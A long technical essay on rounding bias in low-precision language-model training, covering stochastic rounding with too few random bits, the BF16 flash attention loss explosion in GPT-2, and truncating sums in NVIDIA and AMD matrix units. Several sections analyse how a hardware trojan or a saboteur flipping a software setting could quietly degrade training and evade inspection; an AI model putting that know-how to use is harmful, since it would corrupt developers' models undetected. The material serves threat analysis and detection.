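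Rounding to nearest in the forward pass and stochastically for gradients has become common. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports FP4 training on up to 25 trillion tokens with stochastic rounding on gradients. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model trained with NVIDIA's FP4 recipe from start to finish, after a late switch to an 8-bit format had improved the loss but not the accuracy on downstream tasks. *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization* (2026) also combines the two rounding methods in this way. In *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 124 billion parameters with evenly spaced 4-bit numbers, because rounding to FP4's unevenly spaced numbers shrinks values on average, but they still rounded the gradients stochastically.

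*StoSignSGD* (2026) describes a much harsher setup that stores the optimiser's running averages in FP4 as well and rounds the gradients stochastically before the optimiser uses them.

Stochastic rounding does not always stabilise training. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in MXFP4, a version of FP4 with coarser scale factors than NVIDIA's. The run became unstable once they computed the weight gradients in this format. Stochastic rounding did not fix this, but a fixed rotation of the numbers, which spreads outliers across a block, did. They conclude that the instability came from structured errors in the scaling rather than a lack of randomness.

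Several chips now have circuits for stochastic rounding. According to El arar and colleagues, Tesla's D1 and AMD's MI300 can use it to convert FP32 numbers to 8-bit formats, and Graphcore's processors can use it to convert FP32 sums to FP16. NVIDIA's GPUs have supported it since the Blackwell generation, for conversions to 16, 8, 6 and 4 bits. Amazon's Trainium has a global setting that switches 16-bit arithmetic from round to nearest to stochastic rounding.

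The Tesla, AMD and Graphcore chips use enough random bits to make the rounding probabilities exact. Blackwell does so only for 16-bit formats, and seems to use 16 random bits for all smaller formats, which is slightly too few. Amazon has not published how many random bits Trainium uses.

### Deriving the bias

Suppose a number lies a fraction δ of a ULP above its lower neighbour. An ideal circuit draws a random number between 0 and 1, adds it to δ, and rounds up if the total is at least 1. This happens with probability δ, so the average error is zero.

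A real circuit has only N random bits. They form a whole number n between 0 and 2ᴺ − 1, and the simplest implementation rounds up if

δ + n/2ᴺ ≥ 1

The random number n/2ᴺ can be 0 but can never be 1, so its average is slightly less than a half. If δ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the circuit rounds up with probability n/2ᴺ for a given n. Averaged over all values of n, this is

½ − 2^−(N+1)

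The average of δ is ½, so the circuit should round up half the time. With N random bits it rounds up less often than that, so its results are too low by 2^−(N+1) ULP on average, or 0.125 ULP with two bits. Fitzgibbon and Felix checked this by rounding each of a range of values 5,000 times with two random bits, and measured a bias of −0.124 ULP.

In practice δ cannot take every value, because the number comes from another floating-point format. If the input has D more bits of precision than the output, δ is a multiple of 1/2ᴰ, and its average is (1 − 2^−D)/2. When N is no larger than D, the circuit still rounds up with an average probability of (1 − 2^−N)/2. The bias is the difference between the two:

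(2^−D − 2^−N)/2 ULP

The bias is zero when N equals D. BF16 has four more fraction bits than the 8-bit format in Fitzgibbon and Felix's main experiments, so D is 4. With three random bits, the bias is (1/16 − 1/8)/2, or −1/32 ULP.

We can check this by hand. Here δ is a multiple of 1/16, but the random number is a multiple of 1/8. If δ is 2/16, the circuit rounds up only when n is 7, which gives the correct probability of 1/8. If δ is 3/16, it still rounds up only when n is 7, so the probability is 1/8 instead of 3/16. The circuit effectively ignores the last bit of the input. Results are therefore 1/16 ULP too low on average when δ is an odd multiple of 1/16 and correct on average otherwise, for an overall bias of −1/32 ULP.

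The table gives the bias, in ULPs, for that conversion and for FP32 to FP4, where D is 22.

| Random bits | BF16 to 8-bit (D = 4) | FP32 to FP4 (D = 22) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.219 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.094 | −0.125 |
| 3 | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.031 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.002 |
| 16 | 0 | −0.0000075 |

If Blackwell uses this simple scheme, its 16 random bits leave a bias of less than a hundred-thousandth of a ULP in FP4. Cutting the number of random bits to three would make the bias more than 8,000 times larger.

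### Two corrections

Fitzgibbon and Felix's main correction is to round the input to nearest first, keeping only N extra bits, and then apply the simple scheme. The number of random bits now matches the number of extra bits, so the bias disappears. In the example, 1/16 first rounds down to 0 and 3/16 rounds up to 2/8. Both are ties, which go to the even neighbour, so the errors alternate in direction and cancel.

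A simpler correction adds half a step to the random number, making it (n + ½)/2ᴺ. The average is then exactly a half, which removes the bias for inputs of unlimited precision. If the input has D extra bits and fewer than D random bits are used, an upward bias of 2^−(D+1) ULP remains. For the same conversion with three random bits, the bias is +1/32 ULP, equal in size to that of the simple scheme but in the opposite direction.

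### The training experiments

Fitzgibbon and Felix tested these schemes by training language models on the works of Shakespeare with nanoGPT, a small open-source program. They computed the updates in 16 bits and, after every step, rounded the weights to the 8-bit format using three random bits. They kept no higher-precision copy of the weights between steps.

With round to nearest, the loss fell at first and then stagnated. With the simple, biased scheme, it fell and then rose rapidly as training diverged. Both corrected versions converged, and their final losses were slightly below the best loss of the 16-bit run. Fitzgibbon and Felix attribute this to the extra rounding noise, which helps prevent the small model from overfitting its data, and do not expect the same improvement in larger models.

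They then trained a model with the GPT-2 design and 354 million parameters for 30,000 steps. The biased scheme again diverged, though less dramatically.

| Weights | Final loss |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.74 |
| 8-bit, main correction | 3.14 |
| 8-bit, half-step correction | 3.14 |
| 8-bit, simple scheme | 4.06 |

The 8-bit format alone worsened the result by 0.40, and the bias worsened it by another 0.92. The models are tiny by current standards, and Fitzgibbon and Felix warn that the results may not extend to larger ones. They emulated the rounding in software so that they could vary it freely, and did not tune the training settings for 8-bit weights. The experiment therefore shows what such a bias can do in a harsh setup, where every update passes through the faulty rounding, but not what it would do to a typical large run.

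A bias of 1/32 ULP seems to have done so much damage because the circuit discards small increases to positive weights and doubles small decreases on average. For example, an update might be meant to add 1/16 ULP to a positive weight that the 8-bit format can represent exactly. The largest random number is 7/8, which brings the total to only 15/16, so the weight never moves. If the update should instead subtract 1/16 ULP, the circuit lowers the weight with probability 1/8, twice the correct probability. A circuit that handles the sign separately does the same to the magnitudes of negative weights, so it pulls all weights towards zero.

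Unlike a bias inside a matrix multiplication, this one is sure to keep its direction, because the error goes straight into the stored weight.

The half-step correction errs in the opposite direction, doubling small increases and losing small decreases. By the formulas its bias was just as large, yet it ended with the same loss as the unbiased version. Fitzgibbon and Felix do not discuss this contrast. One possible explanation for it is that their optimiser used weight decay, which also pulls weights towards zero and so would counteract an upward bias and reinforce a downward one.

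### A bias that speeds training up

Xia, Massei and colleagues bias their rounding on purpose. Their method uses the sign of the gradient to find which rounding direction lowers the loss, then raises the probability of rounding that way by a fixed amount, ε. Unless the probability reaches 0 or 1, this adds an average error of ε ULP in that direction.

They proved that on convex problems (those whose loss has a single basin) the loss keeps falling on average until the gradient becomes small, even where rounding to nearest would stagnate. The proof requires ε to be at most 0.5 and the computed gradient to have the right sign more often than not. In most of their numerical tests, the method converged about twice as fast as ordinary stochastic rounding.

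In one test, a simple classifier for handwritten digits needed 150 passes through the data in FP32 to reach an error rate of 8.6%. An 8-bit version with ε at 0.1 reached a similar error rate in 82 passes. A small neural network that told 3s from 8s, which is not a convex problem, needed 25 passes instead of 50. With ε at 0.2, the network began to overshoot the minimum, as if the learning rate were too high. The paper recommends an ε of at most 0.1 for 8-bit formats.

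A bias of 0.1 ULP is about three times as large as the one that made nanoGPT diverge, though the two results are not directly comparable because the models and tasks were different. Unlike a fixed bias, a downhill bias also corrects itself, because when a weight passes the minimum, the gradient changes sign and so does the bias. We therefore can't tell much about the harm a rounding bias will do from its size unless we also know its direction.

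### How many random bits are enough

El arar and colleagues worked out how the errors of limited-precision stochastic rounding add up. For a sum of n numbers, they proved that the relative error is, with high probability, at most roughly proportional to

√n · u_p + n · u_(p+r)

Here p is the precision of the format in bits, r is the number of random bits, and u_p is 2^(1−p), the ULP just above 1. The first term is noise and the second is bias. Both grow with n, just as they do with the number of steps in a training run. Each additional random bit halves the bias.

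The two terms are equal when 2ʳ = √n, so a simple rule is to use at least ½ log₂ n random bits. A sum of 8,192 products needs seven bits, and 16 bits are enough for about four billion additions. The bound also contains a factor that measures how much the numbers cancel, which is the sum of their absolute values divided by the absolute value of their sum. This factor is large for gradients near a minimum of the loss, so the bound allows a larger relative error there.

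El arar and colleagues tested the rule by training an image network on CIFAR-10 for 64,000 steps, a run for which it recommends eight random bits. They emulated the rounding in software too, and stored and updated the weights in BF16.

| Rounding of the weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FP32, round to nearest | 92.85% |
| BF16, round to nearest | 91.68% |
| BF16, 3 random bits | about 83%, unstable |
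| BF16, 8 random bits | 92.86% |
| BF16, 15 random bits | 92.99% |

Stochastic rounding with three random bits was much worse than no stochastic rounding. With eight bits it matched FP32, and further bits added almost nothing. These results are only a guide, because on a standard two-variable test problem, three random bits badly slowed progress from one starting point but not from another.

### What a trojan could do with random bits

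Designers have legitimate reasons to use fewer random bits, since generating and processing them takes circuitry and time. Fitzgibbon and Felix note that researchers are increasingly exploring designs with fewer random bits than exact rounding needs. Exact rounding is sometimes impossible anyway, because the result of a division can have infinitely many binary digits and no circuit can match them all with random bits. An inspector who found a rounding circuit with three random bits would probably assume the designer was saving circuitry or time, and might well be right. Three bits in a Blackwell chip would contradict NVIDIA's documentation, but an inspector can't make that check on a chip with no published figure.

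Checking the amount of noise would not reveal the change either. El arar and colleagues' upper limit on the variance of each rounding does not depend on the number of random bits. With fewer bits, the results scatter about as much as before, but around a slightly wrong average.

The quality of the random bits matters too. If the leading bit of the random number were stuck at 0, the number would average about a quarter instead of a half, and the circuit would round low by about a quarter of a ULP. The number of bits would still match the specification. Fitzgibbon and Felix leave quality aside, but they cite work that takes its random bits from digits discarded in nearby calculations and suggests that such sources, which need little extra hardware, may be good enough. Poor random bits could therefore also pass for an attempt to save hardware.

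The damage would depend on what the circuit rounds. A run that keeps its main weights in FP32 is not exposed to the failure in the nanoGPT experiment. In such a run, the trojan would mainly affect the FP4 gradients, making them slightly too small on average. Shrinking all gradients by the same factor would do little harm, but the rest of the effect is harder to predict, because the error depends on where each number lies between its neighbours, and neither group tested few-bit rounding on gradients. Runs that store weights or optimiser averages in very few bits are more exposed, because the errors stay in the stored numbers from one step to the next.

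Stochastic rounding also makes a chip harder to check. Round to nearest always gives the same output for the same input, so an operator can repeat a calculation on a trusted chip and compare every bit. With stochastic rounding, two healthy chips will give different results unless they use the same random bits. The operator can still compare every bit if software supplies the random bits or a seed that generates them. If the chip generates them internally and keeps no record, either neighbouring value is a valid result, so no single output can prove a fault. The operator can then only compare averages over many roundings, which might miss a trojan that acts only under rare conditions.

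## The flash attention loss explosion

Round to nearest can also be biased, even on a correct chip, because the bias can come from the numbers being rounded. The best-documented case is a failure in training GPT-2, a small language model, with BF16 arithmetic. Users of nanoGPT reported that the loss fell normally for several thousand steps and then exploded, and the problem went unexplained for over two years. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2026) traced it to sums that correct hardware kept rounding in the same direction.

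The explanation also shows that rounding errors in a real model can keep pushing the weights in the same direction long enough to do damage.

### Attention and flash attention

Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, times a constant α. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values. In matrix form:

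S = αQKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV

Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, which have their own weight matrices.

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total. The exponentials of very large scores would overflow, so the software first subtracts the token's largest score from all of its scores. This leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the largest score is now 0 and its exponential is exactly 1. If the scores are 5, 5 and 2, the exponentials after subtraction are 1, 1 and about 0.05.

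Flash attention computes attention with less memory. For 1,024 tokens, the score matrix S has about a million entries per head, and flash attention works through it in blocks instead of storing it whole. It multiplies the exponentials of the scores by the values first and divides by the sum of the exponentials at the end.

In the backward pass, flash attention needs a correction term, δ, for each token. (It has nothing to do with the rounding fraction δ in the previous section.) The weights must add up to 1, so raising one score lowers the other weights, and δ accounts for this. The gradient of a score is its weight times the difference between two numbers: the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and δ, which is the weighted average of those slopes. Flash attention calculates δ from the output:

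δ = sum over features of O × dO

Here dO is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, and the features are the entries of the output vector. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same result as averaging the slopes directly, but with rounding, any error in O also enters δ.

### How correct rounding became biased

In the failing model, some tokens had two or more scores tied for the largest, so more than one exponential was exactly 1. The values multiplied by these exponentials were unchanged and entered the sum as plain BF16 numbers. In some features, most of the values were negative.

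Qiu and Yao work through one such sum. The chip adds in FP32 and rounds the result to BF16. The running sum is a BF16 value, −2.40625, plus about −0.00087 from tokens with small weights. The chip then adds a second BF16 value, −2.296875.

| | Decimal | Binary, all times 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | −2.40712 | −1.00110100000111000101110 |
| Next value | −2.296875 | −1.00100110000000000000000 |
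| Exact total | −4.70399 | −10.01011010000111000101110 |
| Rounded to BF16 | −4.71875 | −10.010111 |

The significand (the digits of the number, without its exponent) must have a single 1 before the binary point. The total has two digits there, so the chip shifts it one place to the right and adds one to the exponent. This pushes one more bit beyond the seven that BF16 can store.

The two nearest BF16 numbers are −4.6875 and −4.71875. Their midpoint, −4.703125, is exactly the sum of the two BF16 values being added. Without the small terms, the result would have been a tie and would have rounded to −4.6875, because its last bit is 0. The extra −0.00087 puts the total just past the midpoint, so it correctly rounds to −4.71875, with an error of −0.01476.

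This happens often because the BF16 ULP doubles at 4, from 1/64 to 1/32. The sum of two values between 2 and 4 is therefore either a BF16 number or exactly halfway between two. The tie rule would normally round half of these ties up and half down. When most values are negative, the small terms usually are too, and they make every tie round down. In the other cases, rounding discards the small terms, which causes a tiny upward error.

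If both cases are equally common, the result is too low by almost a quarter of a ULP on average. That is about eight times the bias that made nanoGPT diverge in Fitzgibbon and Felix's experiment. However, their bias affected every weight, while this one affects only some of the sums in attention.

Rounding to nearest is unbiased only if the digits it removes don't favour rounding in one direction. The bias therefore disappears when the exponentials are below 1 and their binary digits are a mix of zeros and ones. Their products with the values then have more digits, so the total can fall anywhere between two BF16 numbers and the rounding errors mostly cancel.

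### From the rounding error to the weights

Qiu and Yao traced the error through one token at step 6,619, shortly before the loss exploded. In two of the 64 features, the output was too low by around 0.01. The gradient dO was negative in the same two features, so multiplying it by these negative errors made δ too large. The gradients were around a millionth, so each error added roughly a hundred-millionth to δ.

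If δ is too large by e, the gradient of every score is too low by e times its weight. The gradient for the query is then too low by αe times the weighted average of the keys. To get the error in the query weight matrix, we multiply this by the token's input vector, x, and add up the results for all tokens:

correct gradient − computed gradient = α × sum over tokens of e × k̄ᵀx

Here k̄ is the token's average key, and both k̄ and x are rows of numbers. Each product k̄ᵀx is a rank-1 matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one another. If these matrices differed at random, their sum would stay small. However, Qiu and Yao found that the average keys and the inputs had a similar structure across tokens and training steps. For example, the matrices for token 50 at step 6,610 and token 718 at step 6,619 had similar columns for the same two input features. The error is therefore close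 to

α × (sum of e) × R

where R is a low-rank matrix that changes little from step to step.

The errors could still have cancelled if the sum of e had kept changing sign. Qiu and Yao tracked it over 100 steps before the failure and found it consistently positive. Because R kept the error's direction nearly constant and the rounding bias kept its sign the same, each update moved the query weights a little further along R, much as the constant bias moved the weight in the one-weight example.

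In that example, the gradient pulled the weight back, but here the drift seems to have reinforced itself. The spectral norm of the query weights, the most they can stretch a vector, grew abnormally. Larger queries produce larger scores, and large scores tie more easily in BF16, whose ULP is already 1 between 128 and 256. Qiu and Yao found that ties for the largest score became more frequent before the loss exploded at around step 7,000. They also link the ties to attention sinks, tokens that receive high scores from many others and are often the first in the text.

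### How they isolated the cause

Qiu and Yao trained a GPT-2 model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer on four NVIDIA A100 GPUs, using about half a million tokens per step. They recorded the batches from a run that failed and reused them in the same order in every later run, so differences in the data could not affect the comparison. They then changed one part of the calculation at a time. Based on the spectral norms, they focused on the second layer.

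| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole matrices instead of blocks | Failed |
| Flash attention in layer 2 only | Failed |
| Standard attention in layer 2 only | Stable |
| δ from the weights and their slopes, not the output | Stable |
| Output recomputed in FP32 for δ | Stable |
| Output in FP32 for six of the 12 heads | Stable |
| Only the exponentials times the values in FP32 | Stable |

The first result ruled out the block-by-block method, the main difference between flash attention and standard attention, as the cause. The others narrowed it to one matrix product and to a few heads in one layer. Qiu and Yao then examined the head with the largest spectral norm and plotted how the error in one output grew as the chip added each token's contribution. They found that the error jumped at tokens whose exponential was exactly 1.

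The loss curve looked normal until the weights had drifted far enough to wreck the model. The run clipped its gradients to a norm of 1 throughout, but this did not prevent the failure.

### The fix and its limits

When several scores tie for the largest, the fix changes the number that the software subtracts from all the scores. The software subtracts a multiple of the largest score, such as twice its value, if that score is positive, and nothing if it is negative. In exact arithmetic the attention weights stay the same, because softmax divides by the total, but none of the exponentials is exactly 1 any more.

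Subtracting a small fixed amount in addition to the largest score would not work. For example, subtracting an extra 1 would turn the largest exponential into e⁻¹, or about 0.36788, which BF16 always rounds down to 0.36719. The values in a feature often share a sign, so these errors would not cancel and would bias δ again.

With the fix, Qiu and Yao trained the small GPT-2 model for 600,000 steps without an explosion, with either AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) or a newer optimiser called Muon. A larger GPT-2 model also remained stable. The AdamW runs used no weight decay, but a weight decay of 0.01 did not prevent the explosion when they used Muon with the original software.

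The findings were consistent across NVIDIA's A100 and RTX 4090 and Huawei's Ascend 910B, as we would expect if the cause was the standard rounding rule rather than a defect in one chip.

Qiu and Yao studied one failure in one family of models, and they caution that their explanation may not apply to other architectures, larger models or formats such as FP8. Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, also has tied maxima and similar error matrices, but Qiu and Yao do not claim it would fail. The fix addresses only this rounding error.

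It can also cause a new failure. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the released version on a 450-million-parameter model. The loss stalled at about 2.3, while the loss with the unmodified software kept falling. The model's attention scores had grown so large that subtracting twice the maximum made all the exponentials almost zero, and rounding errors dominated the output.

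### Other failures through the same term

Chen and colleagues had started with a failure in their own training run, which used FlashAttention-3, a later version of the software. Training was healthy for 25 billion tokens, or about 6,000 steps. Then the length of the gradient grew a thousandfold, and the run ended with a loss of 1.87, compared with 1.67 for an otherwise identical run with FP32 attention. Here the error began in a different operation, an instruction that combines a multiplication and a subtraction. It left the largest score slightly different from zero, which made the output slightly wrong. This error entered the gradient through δ, as in GPT-2.

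To find the cause, they froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed attention's backward pass in FP32 in two of the 24 layers. The typical norm of the whole model's gradient fell from about 5,354 to 18, so almost all of the gradient had been numerical error.

Correcting the instruction stopped the explosion, but the query gradients in the affected layers were still wrong by about twice their own size. A token's score gradients should add up to exactly zero, but rounding each one to BF16 left a small remainder in the sum, which the next multiplication scaled by the size of the keys. In an example with four keys, rounding 1 + 3/1024 to 1 changes one entry of the query gradient from 0 to −24.

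The corrected run looked healthy throughout and ended with a loss of 1.679. The loss was 1.665 with FP32 attention, and a version of the correction that also removed the remainder matched the FP32 result. Chen and colleagues trained each version only once, so the gap of 0.014 could partly be chance. Still, a saboteur might want something very close to this, a small loss of quality that nobody notices.

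Other groups have found the same weak point in lower-precision attention. *Attn-QAT* (2026) reports that gradients explode when the backward pass of 4-bit attention uses the low-precision output, and that keeping a separate high-precision copy of the output prevents this. *SageBwd* (2026) reports that the main weakness in 8-bit attention is the score gradients, because they are very small and combine rounding errors from the forward and backward passes. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3 keep the attention output in FP32 during training.

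Even unbiased rounding of the output can bias δ. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm*, trained three pairs of 390-million-parameter models with stochastic rounding of the attention output and an emulated FP8 backward pass. In the first run of each pair, they calculated δ from the rounded output that the forward pass had used. In the second, they rounded the original output again with new random numbers and calculated δ from the result. The two rounded outputs were equally accurate on average, but in all three pairs the first run failed and the second trained normally. In the first pair, the final loss was 7.31 for the failed run and 3.26 for the other.

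The forward pass calculates the loss from its own rounded output, so dO can depend on the errors in that output but not on those from a fresh rounding. Even if the errors average to zero, their product with dO may not. An arithmetic trojan that disturbed the forward pass might therefore bias the gradient without any circuitry for measuring the gradient, because the effect of the errors on the rest of the network could make dO correlate with them.

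### Could a trojan do the same?

The GPT-2 failure shows that a bias of a fraction of a ULP in one operation can destroy a run after thousands of normal steps. A trojan that skewed the rounding of attention outputs could plausibly have the same effect. The circuit would need no information about the weights, because the stable pattern that makes the errors add up arises in the model itself.

An attacker could not count on this, however, because the same bias might ruin one model and barely affect another. Chen and colleagues also trained three smaller transformers of a more standard design, and at the normal learning rate the models' gradients stayed within 1% of the FP32 reference. Many recent models also use QK normalisation, which rescales the queries and keys, and Qiu and Yao argue that this breaks up the pattern that lets errors accumulate.

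Such a stabiliser could also hide a fault. In *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), errors placed outside attention caused the same runaway growth in the queries and keys, and correcting only the queries and keys kept training stable while the fault remained active. An operator might therefore look for the fault in the wrong part of the model, or never look for it if the stabiliser had suppressed the growth.

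Both investigations found the cause by repeating the calculation with higher precision substituted in, a method that could also help with a suspected trojan. It can reveal a problem before it shows in the training curves. At 23 billion tokens in Chen and colleagues' failing run, the query gradients in two layers were already wrong by about six times their own size, but the overall gradient length was still normal and the loss was only 0.011 higher than with FP32 attention. However, *FLAMIA* (2026) reports that small mismatches between the forward and backward passes can destabilise training even when the gradient at any single step looks almost right, so checking one step could miss them.

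Substituting FP32 also cannot distinguish a trojan from an ordinary numerical problem. If a trojan skewed only BF16 rounding, switching to FP32 would fix the failure, and the engineers would probably conclude that BF16 was too coarse. If it also affected FP32, switching on the same chip might not help. Qiu and Yao also checked the addition bit by bit and found that the result followed the rounding rule. With a trojan, the same check could reveal a result that violated it, but only if the engineers examined an operation in which the trojan was active.

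## Imprecise summation in matrix units

Most of the additions in a training run happen inside matrix units, the circuits that perform many multiply-accumulate operations at once. NVIDIA calls them tensor cores and AMD calls them matrix cores. Qiu and Yao could compare each rounding behind the GPT-2 failure with a published rule, but neither company has fully documented how its matrix units add, so researchers have worked it out by experiment. One generation of NVIDIA chips dropped so many digits when adding that an AI company had to work around it to train its model.

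### How a matrix unit adds

A matrix unit adds a batch of products to a running sum. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic would round after every addition, but Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, point out that this would need relatively expensive circuitry at each one. NVIDIA's units instead add the whole batch together. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, describe the usual procedure:

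1. Multiply each pair of numbers exactly.
2. Find the largest exponent among the products and the running sum.
3. Shift all the other numbers to the right to line up with it, and drop any digits beyond a fixed number of fraction bits.
4. Add the shifted numbers exactly.
5. Convert the total to the output format, usually FP32, and drop any digits that don't fit.

Most of the precision is lost in step 3. Suppose the running sum is 2,048, or 2¹¹, and the unit keeps 13 fraction bits. The unit can then add only multiples of 2¹¹⁻¹³, or 0.25. If the next product is 1.5 × 1.125 = 1.6875, it adds only 1.5, and it adds nothing for a product below 0.25. Dropping digits this way, called truncation, moves every number towards zero, so positive products come out too small and negative ones too large.

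The order of additions matters too. If the unit adds two products of 0.125 to a running sum of 2,048, it loses both. If an earlier step adds them to each other, their sum of 0.25 is kept. The order doesn't matter within one batch, because step 4 is exact, but the software decides which products share a batch and which batch comes first. Khattak and Mikaitis note that NVIDIA's software chooses its multiplication method according to the number format and the shape of the matrices.

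According to PyTorch's *some matrix multiplication engines are not as accurate as we thought*, the area and power of the circuit depend strongly on the precision of the sum. A chip can do all its multiplications in parallel but needs several rounds of adders to combine the products. FP8 multipliers are tiny, while the adders must be much wider to hold products of different sizes.

### What DeepSeek found

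DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran into this limit when it trained DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, mostly in FP8. It used NVIDIA's H800, a version of the Hopper-generation H100 with slower connections between chips. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the chip kept only about 14 bits when it summed FP8 products, compared with 24 in FP32. In a preliminary test with random matrices, where each result was the sum of 4,096 products, the largest relative error was nearly 2%.

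DeepSeek's follow-up, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), gives the width as 13 fraction bits, and Xie and colleagues measured the same width on an H100. The leading 1 brings the total to 14 significant bits.

To reduce the error, DeepSeek interrupted each sum after every 128 products. The software copied the partial sum to the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which added it to a total in full FP32. DeepSeek found that 128 was the shortest interval that improved precision significantly without slowing the chip much. While one group of threads moved its partial sums, another could use the matrix unit. During the same interruption, the ordinary units also multiplied each partial sum by the scale factors of its FP8 inputs.

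In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss with DeepSeek's FP8 recipe stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16. This comparison covers the whole recipe, so it doesn't show how much harm the imprecise sums would have done on their own. DeepSeek called its remedy a compromise and asked for higher precision in future chips.

The same loss of precision can come from a software setting. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, has a fast mode for FP8 that skips the periodic move to higher precision. It is off by default, according to documentation quoted in the forum thread *What does the `use_fast_accum` option do in `torch._scaled_mm`*. A saboteur with access to the training software could turn it on without modifying the hardware.

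### A sum of 4,096 terms

Suppose a circuit with a 14-bit significand adds 4,096 random numbers between 0 and 2, one at a time. Their average is 1, so the total should be about 4,096. Truncation loses half a unit in the last place (ULP) per addition on average, and the ULP grows with the running sum, so most of the loss occurs in the later additions.

| Running sum | ULP | Average loss per addition | Additions | Total loss |
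|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 512 | up to 1/32 | up to 1/64 | 517 | 5 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 529 | 17 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1,092 | 68 |
| Above 2,048 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1,958 | 245 |

Truncation loses about 335 in total, so the circuit's result is about 8% too low. Rounding to nearest in the same format would make most of the errors cancel. Each error would have a variance of ULP²/12, and the square root of the summed variances gives a typical total error of about 3.5, or 0.09%, which is almost a hundred times smaller.

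With truncation, the relative loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms. If the sum reached 16,384, where the ULP is 2, it would stop growing.

Hopper adds products in batches of 32, but this barely reduces the error because it lines up each product with the running sum and truncates it separately. Once the running sum exceeds 2,048, each of the 32 products still loses 1/8 on average. A circuit that summed the 32 products exactly before adding them to the running sum would truncate only 128 times and lose about 11, or 0.3%.

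DeepSeek's remedy helps because it keeps the running sum small. A sum of 128 terms reaches only about 128, where the ULP is still below 0.01, and loses about a third of a unit in total. The 32 partial sums together lose about 11, and adding them in FP32 loses almost nothing more. The relative loss therefore falls from 8% to 0.3%, the same as with exact batches of 32.

Real matrices usually contain both positive and negative numbers, so the running sum stays smaller and some of the losses cancel. DeepSeek described its test matrices only as random, so its 2% is not directly comparable with the 8% here.

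During training, truncation removes a larger share of small products than of large ones, so it does not simply shrink every gradient by the same proportion. When many small contributions to a gradient cancel a few large ones, the true sum is zero but the computed sum may not be, which leaves a lasting bias.

### Measured differences between chips

NVIDIA made FP8 sums more precise in Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Khattak and Mikaitis measured 25 fraction bits, as many as the chip keeps for 16-bit formats. In the example above, the extra 12 bits would cut the loss from 335 to about 0.1. Blackwell's FP4 sums are even more precise. According to Xie and colleagues, the chip sums groups of 16 products exactly, applies the scale factors, and keeps 35 fraction bits when it combines the groups.

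*Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) reports similar measurements on three generations of AMD chips. The table combines the two sets of results. L40S is from NVIDIA's Ada generation, and B200 is from its Blackwell generation.

| Chip | FP16 products added together | Fraction bits kept for FP16 | FP8 products added together | Fraction bits kept for FP8 | Final rounding to FP32 |
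|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | – | – | Truncation |
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | 24 | – | – | Truncation |
| NVIDIA L40S | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 | Truncation |
| NVIDIA H100 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 | Truncation |
| NVIDIA B200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 | Truncation |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | All | – | – | To nearest |
| AMD MI250 | 2 | 23 | – | – | To nearest |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 24 | 16 | 24 | To nearest |

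Newer chips can be less exact than older ones. AMD's MI100 adds four FP16 products exactly and rounds once at the end. The MI250 adds numbers in pairs and rounds after each addition, and the MI300X truncates the products before adding them. Chips from the same company can therefore produce different results for the same matrix multiplication, even when they work as designed.

The final rounding also affects accuracy. Khattak and Mikaitis simulated a B200 that rounded its results to nearest and found that this made it significantly more accurate at emulating one high-precision multiplication with several FP8 multiplications. If someone secretly changed an AMD chip from rounding to truncation in this step, the step would work as it normally does on NVIDIA's chips.

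AMD's MI250 replaces the very smallest FP16 numbers with zero. This undocumented behaviour caused trouble in training because gradients often contain such numbers. Xie and colleagues cite a report by PyTorch's developers that FP16 training may fail to converge as a result. The developers switched to BF16 in the backward pass to avoid the problem, and AMD removed the behaviour in the MI300 series.

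### A downward bias in AMD's MI300 series

MI300 chips sum the products first and then line up the result with the running sum. If the running sum is smaller, they round it towards minus infinity instead of towards zero.

In an extreme example from Xie and colleagues, the chip adds the products 2,048 × 2,048 and −2,048 × 2,048 to a running sum of −0.000001. The products cancel, so the answer should be −0.000001, but the chip returns −0.25. Because the products are as large as 2²², 24 fraction bits can only represent multiples of 0.25, and the chip rounds down to the nearest one. If the running sum were +0.000001, the chip would return 0.

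They then simulated multiplying random matrices whose products were much larger than the running sum. The errors skewed negative, while a hypothetical version of the chip that used truncation had symmetric errors. Unlike a truncation error, this error does not change direction with the sign of the numbers, so it may remain when a gradient's contributions cancel.

Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani expect the practical effect to be small, because the running sum is often larger than the new products. When it is, the chip rounds down the products instead, at a much less significant digit. In their tests of long matrix multiplications, the AMD chips were more accurate than the B200. Neither group trained a model with this rounding, so its effect on training is unknown.

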